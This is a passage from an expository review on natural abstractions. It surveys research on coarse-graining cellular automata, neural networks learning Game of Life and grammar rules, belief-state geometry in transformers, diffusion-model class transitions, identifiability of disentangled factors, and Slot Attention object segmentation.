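The researchers ultimately wanted to detect structures such as hurricanes and atmospheric rivers, which climate scientists often identify with improvised thresholds. *A Physics-Based Approach to Unsupervised Discovery of Coherent Structures in Spatiotemporal Systems* (2017) describes work on fluid flows and climate data as still in progress. Rupe and Crutchfield's 2018 results are all from automata, so they don't show how well the method handles a real storm. Moving from automata to climate data is a large step because temperatures and wind speeds are continuous, so two past cones almost never match exactly. The researcher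 first has to decide which cones are similar enough to count as the same.

### Coarse-grainings that can be checked exactly

Judging a filter involves comparing pictures, and two observers may disagree about how well they match. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, used a criterion that leaves no room for judgement. They divide the row into blocks of N cells and choose a map P that turns each block into one coarse cell. The map is valid if two routes always give the same result:

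run the original rule for N steps, then apply P = apply P, then run a coarse rule for one step.

This must hold for every starting row, without any error. Anyone who cares only about the coarse cells can then forget the original ones.

Rule 146, which outputs 1 for the patterns 001, 100 and 111, is an example. Each coarse cell represents a block of three cells and is 1 only if the block is 111, and each coarse step covers three original steps. Under rule 146, three adjacent 1s can only come from five adjacent 1s in the previous row. A block of 111 therefore requires nine adjacent 1s three steps earlier, so the block and both its neighbours must have been 111. This means a coarse cell is 1 exactly when it and both its neighbours were 1 in the previous coarse step. That is rule 128, one of the simplest rules, although rule 146 looks random.

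Rule 184 is a simple model of traffic. Each 1 is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells in pairs and kept only the number of cars in each pair. The three possible counts correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found valid coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The other 16 were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the variants made by swapping left with right, 0 with 1, or both. They suspect that larger blocks would work for these too, but the number of possible maps soon becomes unmanageable. Even blocks of four cells have 65,534 non-trivial maps onto two values.

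Such success would be very unlikely for arbitrary rules. With blocks of two, about a third of the elementary rules have a valid map onto two values. When Israeli and Goldenfeld drew random rules for four-valued cells, each equivalent to a pair of binary cells, only about one in 16 million had such a map. The elementary rules do better because the behaviour of a large block follows from the same small table applied repeatedly. This supports abstractability, at least in worlds with simple local rules. It also answers Stephen Wolfram's suggestion that many complex systems are inherently unpredictable because nobody can compute their future faster than by running them. Israeli and Goldenfeld argued, first in a short report called *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, that people usually need only coarse information, which may be predictable even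 when the details are not.

A valid coarse-graining can still be useless. One coarse-graining of rule 110 marks a five-cell sequence that the rule never produces, so the coarse row may start with some 1s but is all 0 from then on. In the coarse version of rule 146, blocks of solid 1s shrink from both ends and soon disappear, leaving the row permanently empty. The domain walls that Shalizi and colleagues found in the same rule keep wandering, but the coarse row doesn't show them. Perfect predictability therefore doesn't make a macrovariable natural, since it can be achieved by leaving out everything of interest.

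Many rules also have several valid coarse-grainings. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which descriptions are possible, and people choose among them according to their interests. This conclusion is weaker than the natural abstraction hypothesis, under which different learners should make nearly the same choice.

### Teaching the rule to a neural network

Most neural-network experiments with automata test whether the network learns the low-level rule. Even learning that rule can be difficult. Springer and Kenyon (2020), in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter everywhere on the grid, to predict a board *n* steps ahead. They had worked out by hand that a network with 23*n* + 2 weights can do this perfectly, so 25 weights are enough for one step.

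Networks of this minimal size almost never found the solution. After a million training boards, only 3 of 64 networks (about 4.7%) had learned to predict one step, and none had learned to predict two or more. To succeed more than half the time, networks needed at least three times as many filters for one step and four times as many for two. For three or more steps, even 24 times as many were not enough. Success also depended heavily on the random starting weights. When Springer and Kenyon reversed the sign of just one starting weight in a successful network and retrained it, training failed about 20% of the time.

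These failures are weak evidence about whether the rule is a natural abstraction. The rule is hard to learn partly because a live cell dies if it has either too few or too many live neighbours. *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to learn Game of Life Dynamics* (2026) reports that one step becomes much easier to learn with a different activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input. But *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024), which also used minimal networks, did not produce any that could predict three or more steps.

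Newer experiments test whether a network can work out an unfamiliar rule from examples. In *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?* (2026), a standard two-layer transformer scored 100 when the rule was known but only 25.8 in unseen worlds. Adding layers did not reliably help. A four-layer version scored 85.6, but a six-layer version scored only 37.3. Giving the two-layer version direct access to the 3 × 3 patch around each cell raised its score to 99.9, and a specialised design with only 2,600 parameters reached 100. Locality matters a great deal here, as it does in Wentworth's linear networks, but in this case the experimenters had to build it into the learner.

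Transformers can also fill gaps in a rule. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) withholds the outputs for some neighbourhood patterns during training. The network can still learn these outputs, because wrong predictions for them lead to errors in later rows that are shown during training.

### Gliders as a shortcut

A network that has learned the rule and has time to apply it repeatedly can compute every cell without representing gliders. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that objects such as gliders become useful when an observer doesn't have time to do this. To predict a Game of Life board many steps ahead, such an observer could learn the kinds of object, their speeds and what happens when they collide. The resulting program is longer than the rule itself but runs faster.

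To measure the extra structure, they consider all programs P that assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

(length of P) + (average of log₂ 1/P(X)).

The first term is the *epiplexity*, the amount of structure the observer has to learn. The second is what still looks random to the observer. In practice, the programs are neural networks. A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's training loss curve and its final loss, so the estimate is higher for data that the network keeps learning from for a long time.

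Finzi and colleagues trained transformers to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead under three rules. Rule 15 produces a periodic pattern, which the networks soon learned completely. They made no progress on rule 30, one of the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld couldn't coarse-grain. On rule 54, they improved slowly for as long as training continued, so rule 54 had by far the highest epiplexity of the three.

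For rule 54, Finzi and colleagues then compared transformers that predict the final row directly with looped ones that can work through the rows in between. At small computing budgets, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose with the budget. Above a certain budget, the looped networks suddenly did better, and the epiplexity dropped sharply. The researchers think the looped networks had probably learned to apply the rule step by step, while the direct ones had been learning more and more about particles and their collisions.

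The measurements show how much structure the networks learned but don't identify it, so the link to particles is only a plausible interpretation. An experimenter could test this link by training a probe to read particle positions from the direct networks, since Hanson and Crutchfield have already catalogued rule 54's particles. Finzi and colleagues also haven't proved that the Game of Life needs more and more structure in this sense. They expect a proof to be difficult because small changes to the rule can destroy its emergent behaviour.

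Abstraction was needed in the gas because measurements were imprecise, but in rule 54 the observer sees every cell exactly and lacks only the time to compute. If particles are useful because computation is limited, learners with similar computing budgets might converge on them, while a learner with a much larger budget could ignore them and run the rule. Finzi and colleagues expect this to be uncommon outside toy worlds, since simulating natural data from the basic laws of physics would take more computation than any physical observer could perform.

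## Grammars and hidden processes: do networks learn the planted structure?

Many simulated worlds that generate strings of symbols have planted variables, unlike gliders, which are variables that people noticed. The program makes a series of hidden choices and outputs only the resulting string. The experimenter trains a network on these strings and checks whether it comes to represent the choices.

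### A grammar and one of its strings

A *context-free grammar* is a set of rules for replacing symbols, where each rule applies regardless of the neighboring symbols. To generate a string, the program starts with one root symbol and keeps replacing symbols with short sequences of others until no remaining symbol has a replacement rule. In a grammar of English, the root might be "sentence", which becomes "noun phrase, verb phrase", and so on down to words.

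Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, use grammars whose strings contain only the symbols 1, 2 and 3. These are a few rules from one of them, where every number above 3 is a hidden symbol:

- 13 → 11 12
- 11 → 8 8
- 12 → 9 8
- 8 → 1 2, or 8 → 3 3 1
- 9 → 3 3

Starting from 13, one possible derivation is:

```
13
11        12
8   8     9   8
12  331   33  12
```

The learner sees only 123313312. The sequence 331 occurs twice in it. The first is a single 8, while the second is a 9 followed by the first digit of another 8. You can tell them apart only by the next digit. The first 331 is followed by a 3, and no rule for the lowest hidden symbols starts with 1 3, while the second is followed by a 2, which none of those rules produces by itself. Full strings in this grammar run to hundreds of symbols. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a person who had the rules might need scratch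 paper and half an hour to check one.

The hidden symbols satisfy mediation by construction. If you know a stretch of the string came from an 8, the rest of the string gives no further information about which of the 8's rules produced it. Redundancy is less certain, because the rest of the string usually narrows down the hidden symbol without determining it.

### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, designed a grammar simple enough to calculate how many examples a network needs. Their *Random Hierarchy Model* has five parameters:

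- *n_c*, the number of classes, which serve as root symbols
- *v*, the number of different symbols at each lower level
- *m*, the number of rules for each symbol, whose interchangeable outputs are called synonyms
- *s*, the number of symbols that each rule produces
- *L*, the number of levels

The builder draws the rules at random, except that two different symbols never share an output. A network receives strings labelled with their classes and has to classify new ones.

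Take *n_c* = *v* = *m* = 8, *s* = 2 and *L* = 3. Each string has 2³ = 8 symbols. Generating one takes 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 choices of rule with 8 options each, so each class contains 8⁷, or about 2.1 million, strings. All eight classes together contain 16.8 million. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, the number of examples a deep network needs is of the order

n_c × m^L = 8 × 8³ = 4,096,

which is one string in every 4,096.

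So few are enough because the network can group synonyms. The first two symbols of each string can form 64 pairs, eight for each of the eight hidden symbols above them. Pairs from the same hidden symbol are synonyms. Within each class they have the same true frequency, because the class influences the pair only through the hidden symbol. Pairs from different hidden symbols usually have different frequencies, because the random rules happen to favour some hidden symbols in some classes. Grouping the pairs by their frequencies across classes therefore reveals the hidden symbols. Replacing each pair with its hidden symbol shortens the string from eight symbols to four, and repeating the process shortens it to two and then to the class itself.

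The counts must be accurate enough to show these differences. The true frequencies typically vary by a fraction √(mv/m^L) of their average, which is √(64/512), or about 35%. With *P* examples, a given pair occurs in a given place and class about P/(n_c·m·v) times, and the random error in a count is roughly its square root. The two are equal when

mv/m^L = n_c·m·v/P, so P = n_c·m^L.

At 4,096 examples, the average count is 8 and its random error about 2.8, which is again 35%.

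In this example, a learner needs the labels to find the hidden symbols. The rules use all 64 pairs at every level, so all strings of eight symbols are equally likely, and without labels the data would be pure noise. The hidden symbols are a good summary of a string only if the goal is to predict its class.

### Measuring whether a network groups synonyms

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers on many versions of the grammar. The number of examples needed to bring the error below a tenth of the error from random guessing closely followed n_c·m^L. Fully connected networks deeper than the grammar behaved similarly. Networks with only two layers needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of strings. Deep networks also failed to learn efficiently when trained in a way that leaves their internal features almost unchanged.

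To look inside the networks, Cagnetta and colleagues replaced groups of symbols with random synonyms and measured the effect on each layer:

sensitivity = (average squared change in the layer's activity after swapping synonyms) / (average squared difference between two unrelated strings).

A value near 1 means that swapping synonyms changes the layer's output as much as substituting a completely different string would, and a value near 0 means the swap has almost no effect. Sensitivity fell from near 1 to near 0 at about the number of examples the network needed to learn the task. In the network trained on the eight-class grammar, swaps at the lowest level had almost no effect from the second layer up, and swaps one level higher had almost no effect from the third layer up. This is stronger evidence than a probe alone would give, because it shows what information the network has discarded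 as well as what it has kept.

Cagnetta and colleagues also built grammars in which every group of symbols is equally common in every class. The hidden symbols still determine the class, but counting no longer reveals them. Deep networks did little better than guessing on these grammars, even after training on more than 90% of all possible strings. In the simplest such grammar, the class depends on whether the number of 1s is odd or even, which a program that solves linear equations can learn from a few examples. So even when the data determine a planted variable, one kind of learner can miss it while another finds it.

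### Language models that see only strings

Allen-Zhu and Li trained GPT-2, a small early language model, without labels to predict the next symbol in strings from seven grammars, each with seven levels counting the root and the string itself. The trained networks usually completed unfamiliar beginnings so that the whole string obeyed the grammar. Memorising could not explain this, since the hardest grammar probably has more than 10⁸⁰ strings.

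They then trained linear probes to predict the hidden symbol above each position, at every level. The table shows the percentage correct on the hardest grammar. "Rotary" is a version of GPT-2 with a newer way of encoding positions. DeBERTa is a language model that learns by filling in missing symbols instead of predicting the next one.

| Hidden symbols | GPT-2 | Rotary | DeBERTa | Untrained GPT-2 |
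|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the string | 100 | 100 | 100 | 71.3 |
| One level up | 97.6 | 97.7 | 99.6 | 49.9 |
| Two levels up | 94.3 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 44.6 |
| Three levels up | 88.4 | 93.3 | 84.0 | 59.1 |
| Just below the root | 85.9 | 94.2 | 77.5 | 68.6 |

The last column shows how well a probe does on a network that has learned nothing. It does this well partly because there are only three symbols to choose from at each level. Trained networks clearly scored higher. Two other versions of GPT-2, whose attention could not depend on the content of the string, scored about as well as the rotary version, so networks with quite different attention mechanisms learned the same hidden symbols.

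DeBERTa did worse near the root. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that the 20 or so neighbouring symbols are usually enough to fill in a missing one, so the model rarely needs to know the highest levels during training. If they are right, how much the planted symbols count as information at a distance depends on the training task.

A probe could also read a phrase's hidden symbol from the activity at or next to the phrase's last symbol. The networks' attention tended to link the end of one phrase with the end of the phrase before. This resembles dynamic programming, the textbook method for analysing such strings, which works out what each short stretch could be and then combines neighbouring stretches into longer ones. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) proves by construction that deep transformers can predict the next word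 for grammars of fixed depth, but it does not show that training will find such a solution.

### Short-range structure first

Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, compared networks with *belief propagation*, an algorithm that can infer the hidden symbols behind a string. Each string starts as one root symbol and grows to 16 symbols through four rounds in which every symbol splits in two. Because the tree always has the same shape, belief propagation can compute the exact probability of every hidden symbol by passing evidence up the tree from the string to the root and then back down.

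Their main tool, hierarchical filtering, removes the upper part of the structure. With the filter set to *k*, the program draws each symbol *k* levels below the root independently, given only the root, and generates the levels below as usual. At *k* = 0 the whole tree is intact, and at *k* = 4 the symbols in the string are related only through the root.

Transformers trained to identify the root of filtered strings did exactly as well on unfiltered strings as belief propagation that wrongly assumed the filter. This is good evidence that they had learned a close equivalent of the algorithm, since they shared its mistakes as well as its successes. Other transformers learned to fill in a missing symbol. Their predictions matched belief propagation on heavily filtered trees early in training, then matched versions that included more and more of the tree, so they learned the short-range structure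 first. Probes showed a similar order across the layers, with the nth layer identifying hidden symbols up to a height of about n in the tree.

These transformers resemble DeBERTa in training task and general design, but they learned the whole hierarchy. This may be because the strings are only 16 symbols long, so no part of the tree is very far from the gap.

In real sentences, the shape of the tree varies. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside-Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, used a version of the Random Hierarchy Model in which each hidden symbol becomes either two or three symbols. With three levels, this allows 1,872 tree shapes. The transformers had to predict the last symbol of a string, and Parley tested them on the tree in which every hidden symbol becomes three, which has only about a one in 8,000 chance of appearing in training.

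The error fell in stages whose heights Parley could calculate. With eight symbols per level and a quarter of all possible combinations allowed, a network that looks only at the two symbols before the last one should reach an error of about

ln 2 + 0.75 × ln 2 ≈ 1.21.

The second term arises because the network can't distinguish whether the last three symbols form one group or only the last two do. A network that has learned they form a group of three should reach ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The transformers paused near both values. When they reached the lower one, probes could read the hidden symbol of the preceding group, which is evidence about where the groups begin and end. The highest hidden symbol that Parley probed became readable only in the final stage.

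With a fixed tree, a three-layer transformer processed the grammar from the bottom up, one level per layer. With varying trees, three-layer transformers in Parley's experiments did not reach the best possible error. In deeper transformers, the highest hidden symbol became readable around the middle of the network, and the second half gradually refined the prediction. The networks organised the same planted variables very differently. Parley also mentions a 2026 formal proof that deep convolutional networks trained one layer at a time learn the original, fixed-tree model.

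### When the observer can't know the hidden state

In an unambiguous grammar, a complete string determines its hidden symbols. But an observer often has to make predictions before the evidence is complete. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied *hidden Markov processes*, which move at random between hidden states and output a symbol at each move.

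Their simplest example repeats a cycle of three outputs: a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. The hidden state is the position in the cycle. An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment considers all three positions equally likely. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. The fixed 0 could not have produced it, the fixed 1 certainly would have, and the random bit would have done so half the time. The fixed 1 is therefore twice as likely as the random bit to be the source, so there is a 2/3 chance that the random bit comes next and a 1/3 chance that the fixed 0 does. In general, if η is a list of the current probabilities and T(x) is a table of the chances of outputting *x* while moving from each state to each other state, the new list is

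η′ = η T(x) / (sum of the entries of η T(x)).

| Seen so far | Fixed 0 next | Fixed 1 next | Random bit next | Chance that the next symbol is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each list of probabilities is a *belief state*. The process has three hidden states, but an observer can pass through seven belief states. Three rows in the table give the same chance for the next symbol but different chances for the one after, so a network that kept only its prediction of the next symbol would lose information it needs one step later.

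A belief about three hidden states consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. For a process called Mess3, whose three hidden states an observer can never identify with certainty, the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on strings from Mess3 and fitted a linear map from its 64 internal numbers to the correct beliefs. The mapped points formed the fractal, which gradually became sharper during training. The map also worked on data that had not been used to fit it. When they shuffled the beliefs among the strings, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone did not produce the fractal.

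To test whether a network stores more than its next prediction, Shai and colleagues used a process that outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. Mess3 can't test this, because each of its belief states gives a different next-symbol prediction. The random-bit process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol prediction. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The beliefs could be read only from all the layers together.

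These experiments show that a network trained to predict may learn a different variable from the hidden state the builder wrote down. The network represents what an observer can infer about that state. Many different hidden processes can generate exactly the same strings, so the data need not determine the builder's version. An experimenter who probes only for the true state could report a failure when the network has learned everything there is to learn. This problem mostly disappears in the unambiguous grammars, because a complete phrase leaves no uncertainty about its hidden symbol.

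Shai and colleagues point to a follow-up project that found the same belief geometry in recurrent networks, which process a string one symbol at a time. They also describe a hand-built transformer that predicts the two-bit process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require a linear representation, although training seems to favour one.

### How networks build beliefs, and what large models do

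A transformer can't apply the update rule one symbol at a time, because its attention processes all earlier positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found that attention in a one-layer transformer instead adds up separate corrections:

approximate belief = starting belief + Σ (belief given one earlier symbol alone − starting belief).

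The result is also a fractal, but not the correct one. The rest of the layer then turns it into the correct belief geometry. Someone who looked only at the intermediate stage would find a highly structured variable that doesn't match that geometry.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, planted five independent processes and combined their outputs into single symbols, with 432 possible combinations. Nothing in the data marked the five parts. Each process has three hidden dimensions, so a belief about the whole system varies in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, whereas five separate beliefs need only 5 × 2 = 10. The trained networks used about 10, and networks wide enough to hold all 242 gave similar results. When the experimenters made the processes depend on one another, separate beliefs became less accurate, but the networks still learned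 them first and added dimensions later. This supports the idea that learners tend to learn short summaries even when they lose some accuracy by doing so. In *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), two processes influence each other, and a linear probe recovered a transformer's beliefs about both almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992).

All these networks had been trained on the process they were tested on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six existing language models strings of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes, 30 of them newly invented. The models learned to predict the letters without further training, usually within the first 5,000 to 10,000. Linear probes recovered the correct beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process.

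Balcells and colleagues also overwrote the models' internal activity at the last ten positions with the activity that would encode different beliefs, and the predictions shifted to match. Inserting random beliefs did not have this effect. The intervention may have worked partly by changing the next-letter prediction, which is a linear function of the belief. The researchers also chose processes that the models could predict well and whose beliefs have a distinctive shape, and the smallest model did much worse on some of them. The result still matters for the convergence claim because the models came from three developers and had trained on ordinary data, not on these processes.

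### A prediction about photographs

The Random Hierarchy Model also makes a prediction about data not generated by a grammar. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart tested it in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024), using a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. They added noise to an image for a time *t*, let the network remove it, and compared the result with the original.

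For strings from the toy grammar, belief propagation gives the best possible result of removing noise. Let *p* be the probability that the noisy data give to the correct symbol at one level, and *f* the fraction of all possible groups of *s* symbols that the rules allow. Averaged over random rules, the probability for the correct symbol one level up is approximately

p′ = [p^s + f(1 − p^s)(m − 1)/(mv − 1)] / [p^s + f(1 − p^s)].

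With *v* = 32, *m* = 8 and *s* = 2, the rules allow 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs, so *f* = 0.25. Starting from *p* = 0.4, repeated use of the formula gives 0.45, 0.51, 0.60 and so on, reaching 0.99 after ten levels. Starting from *p* = 0.2, *p* falls to 0.03, no better than guessing among 32 symbols. The threshold is about 0.29. If *p* starts above it, errors can be corrected using neighbouring symbols, because most wrong combinations break the rules. Otherwise, the evidence for the class disappears on the way up the tree. This threshold exists only if *s* × *f* is less than 1.

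As the noise increases, low-level features should change smoothly, but the class should change suddenly at a threshold. Beyond that threshold, the example should belong to a new class but keep some of the original's low-level features.

Sclocchi and colleagues looked for this pattern in 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Since nobody knows the hidden variables of a photograph, they used the layers of a separate image classifier to stand in for the levels of the hierarchy. When they started reversing the process about halfway to pure noise, the classifier's final output suddenly stopped resembling its output for the original image. The early layers' outputs changed gradually, and past the transition they stayed closer to those for the original image than the later layers' outputs did. In one example, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and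 ears.

A sudden change of class isn't specific to hierarchies, because it also occurs in simpler models where the data form separate clusters. The crossing of the curves is more informative, because Sclocchi and colleagues show that those simpler models don't reproduce it. Using the classifier's layers as a stand-in is the weak point, since their hierarchy may come partly from the classifier's design. However, classifiers with a different architecture and various widths and depths gave qualitatively the same result.

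A follow-up, *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024), looked for a further sign of hierarchy in both images and text. In the toy grammar, a change high in the tree alters many symbols together, so changes should be correlated over the longest distances near the transition. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports such a peak for 344 photographs, with correlations spanning the whole image when noise was added for 60 to 70% of the full duration. This test used a different network, CLIP, to represent the images, so a quirk of one classifier is a less likely explanation. The result supports some kind of hierarchy in photographs but doesn't identify the hidden variables.

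## Rendered scenes: recovering objects and their properties

Unlike a photograph, a scene drawn by a computer program comes with a complete list of its hidden variables. The program chooses each object's shape, colour, size and position, then computes the pixels. These choices are planted variables, and people have everyday words for most of them, so rendered scenes provide evidence about human-compatibility as well as convergence.

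### Images with an answer key

The simplest standard collection is *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017). Each image shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, in one of 6 sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination appears exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. *3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) also includes every combination of its factors once, in 480,000 colour images of a single object in a room. Its six factors are floor hue, wall hue, object hue, scale, shape and orientation.

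Other collections put several objects in each image. *Multi-Object Datasets* (Kabra, Burgess and colleagues, 2019) includes Multi-dSprites, which has up to five sprites per image, some partly hidden behind others. It also includes a version of *CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), a set of three-dimensional scenes with three to ten simple solids, designed to test whether a system can answer questions about a picture. Kabra and colleagues dropped the questions, rendered new scenes, and added masks that record which object each pixel belongs to.

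Researchers use these collections for two aims. When a scene has a single object, they want the learner to have a separate internal variable for each factor, such as size or colour, which they call a *disentangled* representation. When it has several objects, they first want the learner to group the pixels that belong to the same object and to store each object's properties in a separate place.

### Why images alone don't determine the factors

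In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that the first aim is impossible without further assumptions. The factors are not *identifiable*, meaning that the data do not determine them uniquely, even if you ignore harmless relabellings such as reordering them.

Suppose a program draws an object's size z₁ and brightness z₂ independently from bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two new variables:

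u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

Each of these also follows a bell curve with variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for Gaussian variables like these, zero covariance means independence. You can also see this from the joint density of z₁ and z₂, which is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2). The density depends only on the distance from the origin, so turning the axes by 45° doesn't change it.

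A second program could therefore draw u₁ and u₂ at random, convert them back to a size and a brightness, and render the same images with the same frequencies. Its independent factors would be the two mixtures, so raising u₁ by 1 would raise both size and brightness by 0.71. A learner given only the images can't tell which program made them, however many it is given.

The theorem also applies to factors with other continuous distributions, because you can stretch each factor into a bell curve, rotate, and stretch back. Rival factors are even easier to construct in dSprites, where every combination of values appears once. You can reassign the combinations to the images in any order, and the factors will still be independent and evenly distributed.

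This result doesn't rule out the natural abstraction hypothesis, because learners could still converge on the same summary. Mediation and redundancy are conditions on information, so if size and brightness together satisfy them, u₁ and u₂ together do too. But people divide that summary into size and brightness, and the theorem shows that the images alone give a learner no reason to divide it the same way.

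### 12,600 attempts at disentanglement

Training methods have biases that might happen to favour the human factors. To test this, Locatello and colleagues compared six methods, all variational autoencoders with ten latent variables and a penalty meant to encourage disentanglement. They trained each method with six penalty strengths, seven image sets and 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. They kept the network design and the other training settings the same throughout.

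They scored every model with six measures of disentanglement. One of these, the *mutual information gap*, finds the two latent variables that share the most information with a given factor, subtracts the smaller amount from the larger, and divides the result by the factor's total information. Horizontal position in dSprites has 32 equally common values, or 5 bits. If the best latent variable shares 4 bits with it and the second best shares 1, the score is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ would score zero on size because they share equal amounts of information with it, even though together they determine it exactly.

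Five of the six measures broadly agreed, though more closely on some image sets than on others. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), stresses that the measures also differ systematically.

The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in the scores, averaged over measures and image sets. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, and runs with a poor setting often outscored runs with a good one because they had a better seed.

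Without the true factors, the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good runs. Reconstruction error and similar quantities showed no clear relationship with the scores. Transferring settings didn't help much either. The best setting from one image set did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3% of trials on another image set, compared with 80.7% on the same image set with a new seed.

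A variational autoencoder represents each image by an average and a spread for every latent variable, and draws random samples from them during training. Stronger penalties generally made the samples for different variables less correlated, but the averages, which researchers normally use as the representation, usually became more correlated.

Networks that differed only in their random starting point organised the same factors differently, which is clear evidence against a strong version of convergence. They may still have captured the same information, because most of the scores penalise mixing factors even when no information is lost. The result also casts some doubt on SciNet's tidy pendulum variables, because Iten and colleagues relied on a similar preference for independent variables.

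### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Restricting how the program turns factors into data can rule out the rotated factors. If the data are a linear mixture of independent factors that don't follow bell curves, a classical method called independent component analysis can recover the factors up to order and scale. For example, if two independent factors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, their combinations fill a square, and turning the axes by 45° makes the square a diamond. At a corner of the diamond, one variable is at its maximum and the other must be zero, so the rotated variables are not independent. The mixture has to be linear because the theorem allows stretching as well as rotation.

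Researchers can also give the learner extra information, such as pairs of images that differ in only one factor. If only the size changes, z₁ changes and z₂ doesn't, whereas both u₁ and u₂ change. The learner can therefore prefer the coordinates in which such pairs differ in a single variable. Video can help in a similar way if the factors change regularly over time, and Locatello and colleagues considered this one of the most promising directions. They also suggested letting the learner interact with the scene, or telling it which images belong to the same group.

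Several of these assumptions are plausible for learners in the physical world, which see things move and can push them around. Shuffled still images are a harder test than the physical world in this respect. But each assumption has to match how the data was generated, so the factors a learner finds depend partly on its built-in preferences.

### Slots that compete for pixels

The leading method for separating objects appeared in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020). A *slot* is a list of numbers that can describe any one object. The method works as follows:

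1. A convolutional network turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, each describing a small region and its position.
2. The program draws the starting values of all the slots at random from the same distribution.
3. It computes a match score between every feature vector and every slot. For each feature vector, a *softmax* turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. If the scores for two slots are 2 and 0, the shares are e²/(e² + 1) = 88% and 12%.
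4. Each slot receives the average of the feature vectors, weighted by its shares, and a small recurrent network uses this average to update the slot.
5. Steps 3 and 4 run three times in total.
6. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask. The masks also add up to 1 at every pixel, and the program uses them to blend the pictures into one image.

The only training signal is the squared difference between this image and the original. The slots compete because, in step 3, each region's shares add up to 1 across the slots, so a region that goes mostly to one slot has little left for the others. In ordinary attention, each slot's shares would add up to 1 instead, and several slots could all take the same object. The procedure resembles k-means clustering, which alternates between assigning points to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points.

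### How well the objects come out

To score the result, researchers compare the masks with the true ones using the *adjusted Rand index*. It counts pairs of pixels that belong together, so it doesn't matter which slot holds which object:

ARI = (B − C)/(A − C).

B is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings. A is the average of two counts, the pairs together in the true grouping and the pairs together in the learner's. C is the value of B expected by chance. A perfect match scores 1 and a random grouping scores about 0.

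For example, suppose two objects cover three pixels each, and the learner puts one pixel of the first object with the second. The true groups contain 3 + 3 = 6 pairs, and the learner's groups of two and four contain 1 + 6 = 7, so A = 6.5. Four pairs are together in both groupings, so B = 4. Six pixels form 15 pairs, so C = 6 × 7/15 = 2.8. The index is 1.2/3.7, or 0.32, because a single error lowers the index a lot in such a tiny image.

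The table shows the scores as percentages. Those for Slot Attention are averages over five training runs. CLEVR6 contains the CLEVR scenes with at most six objects, and each image in Tetrominoes has three Tetris-like pieces. IODINE and MONet are earlier slot-based systems. The baseline replaces Slot Attention with a plain network that has a fixed order of slots.

| | CLEVR6 | Multi-dSprites | Tetrominoes |
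|---|---|---|---|
| Slot Attention | 98.8 | 91.3 | 99.5 |
| IODINE | 98.8 | 76.7 | 99.2 |
| MONet | 96.2 | 90.4 | – |
| Baseline | 60.4 | 60.3 | 25.1 |

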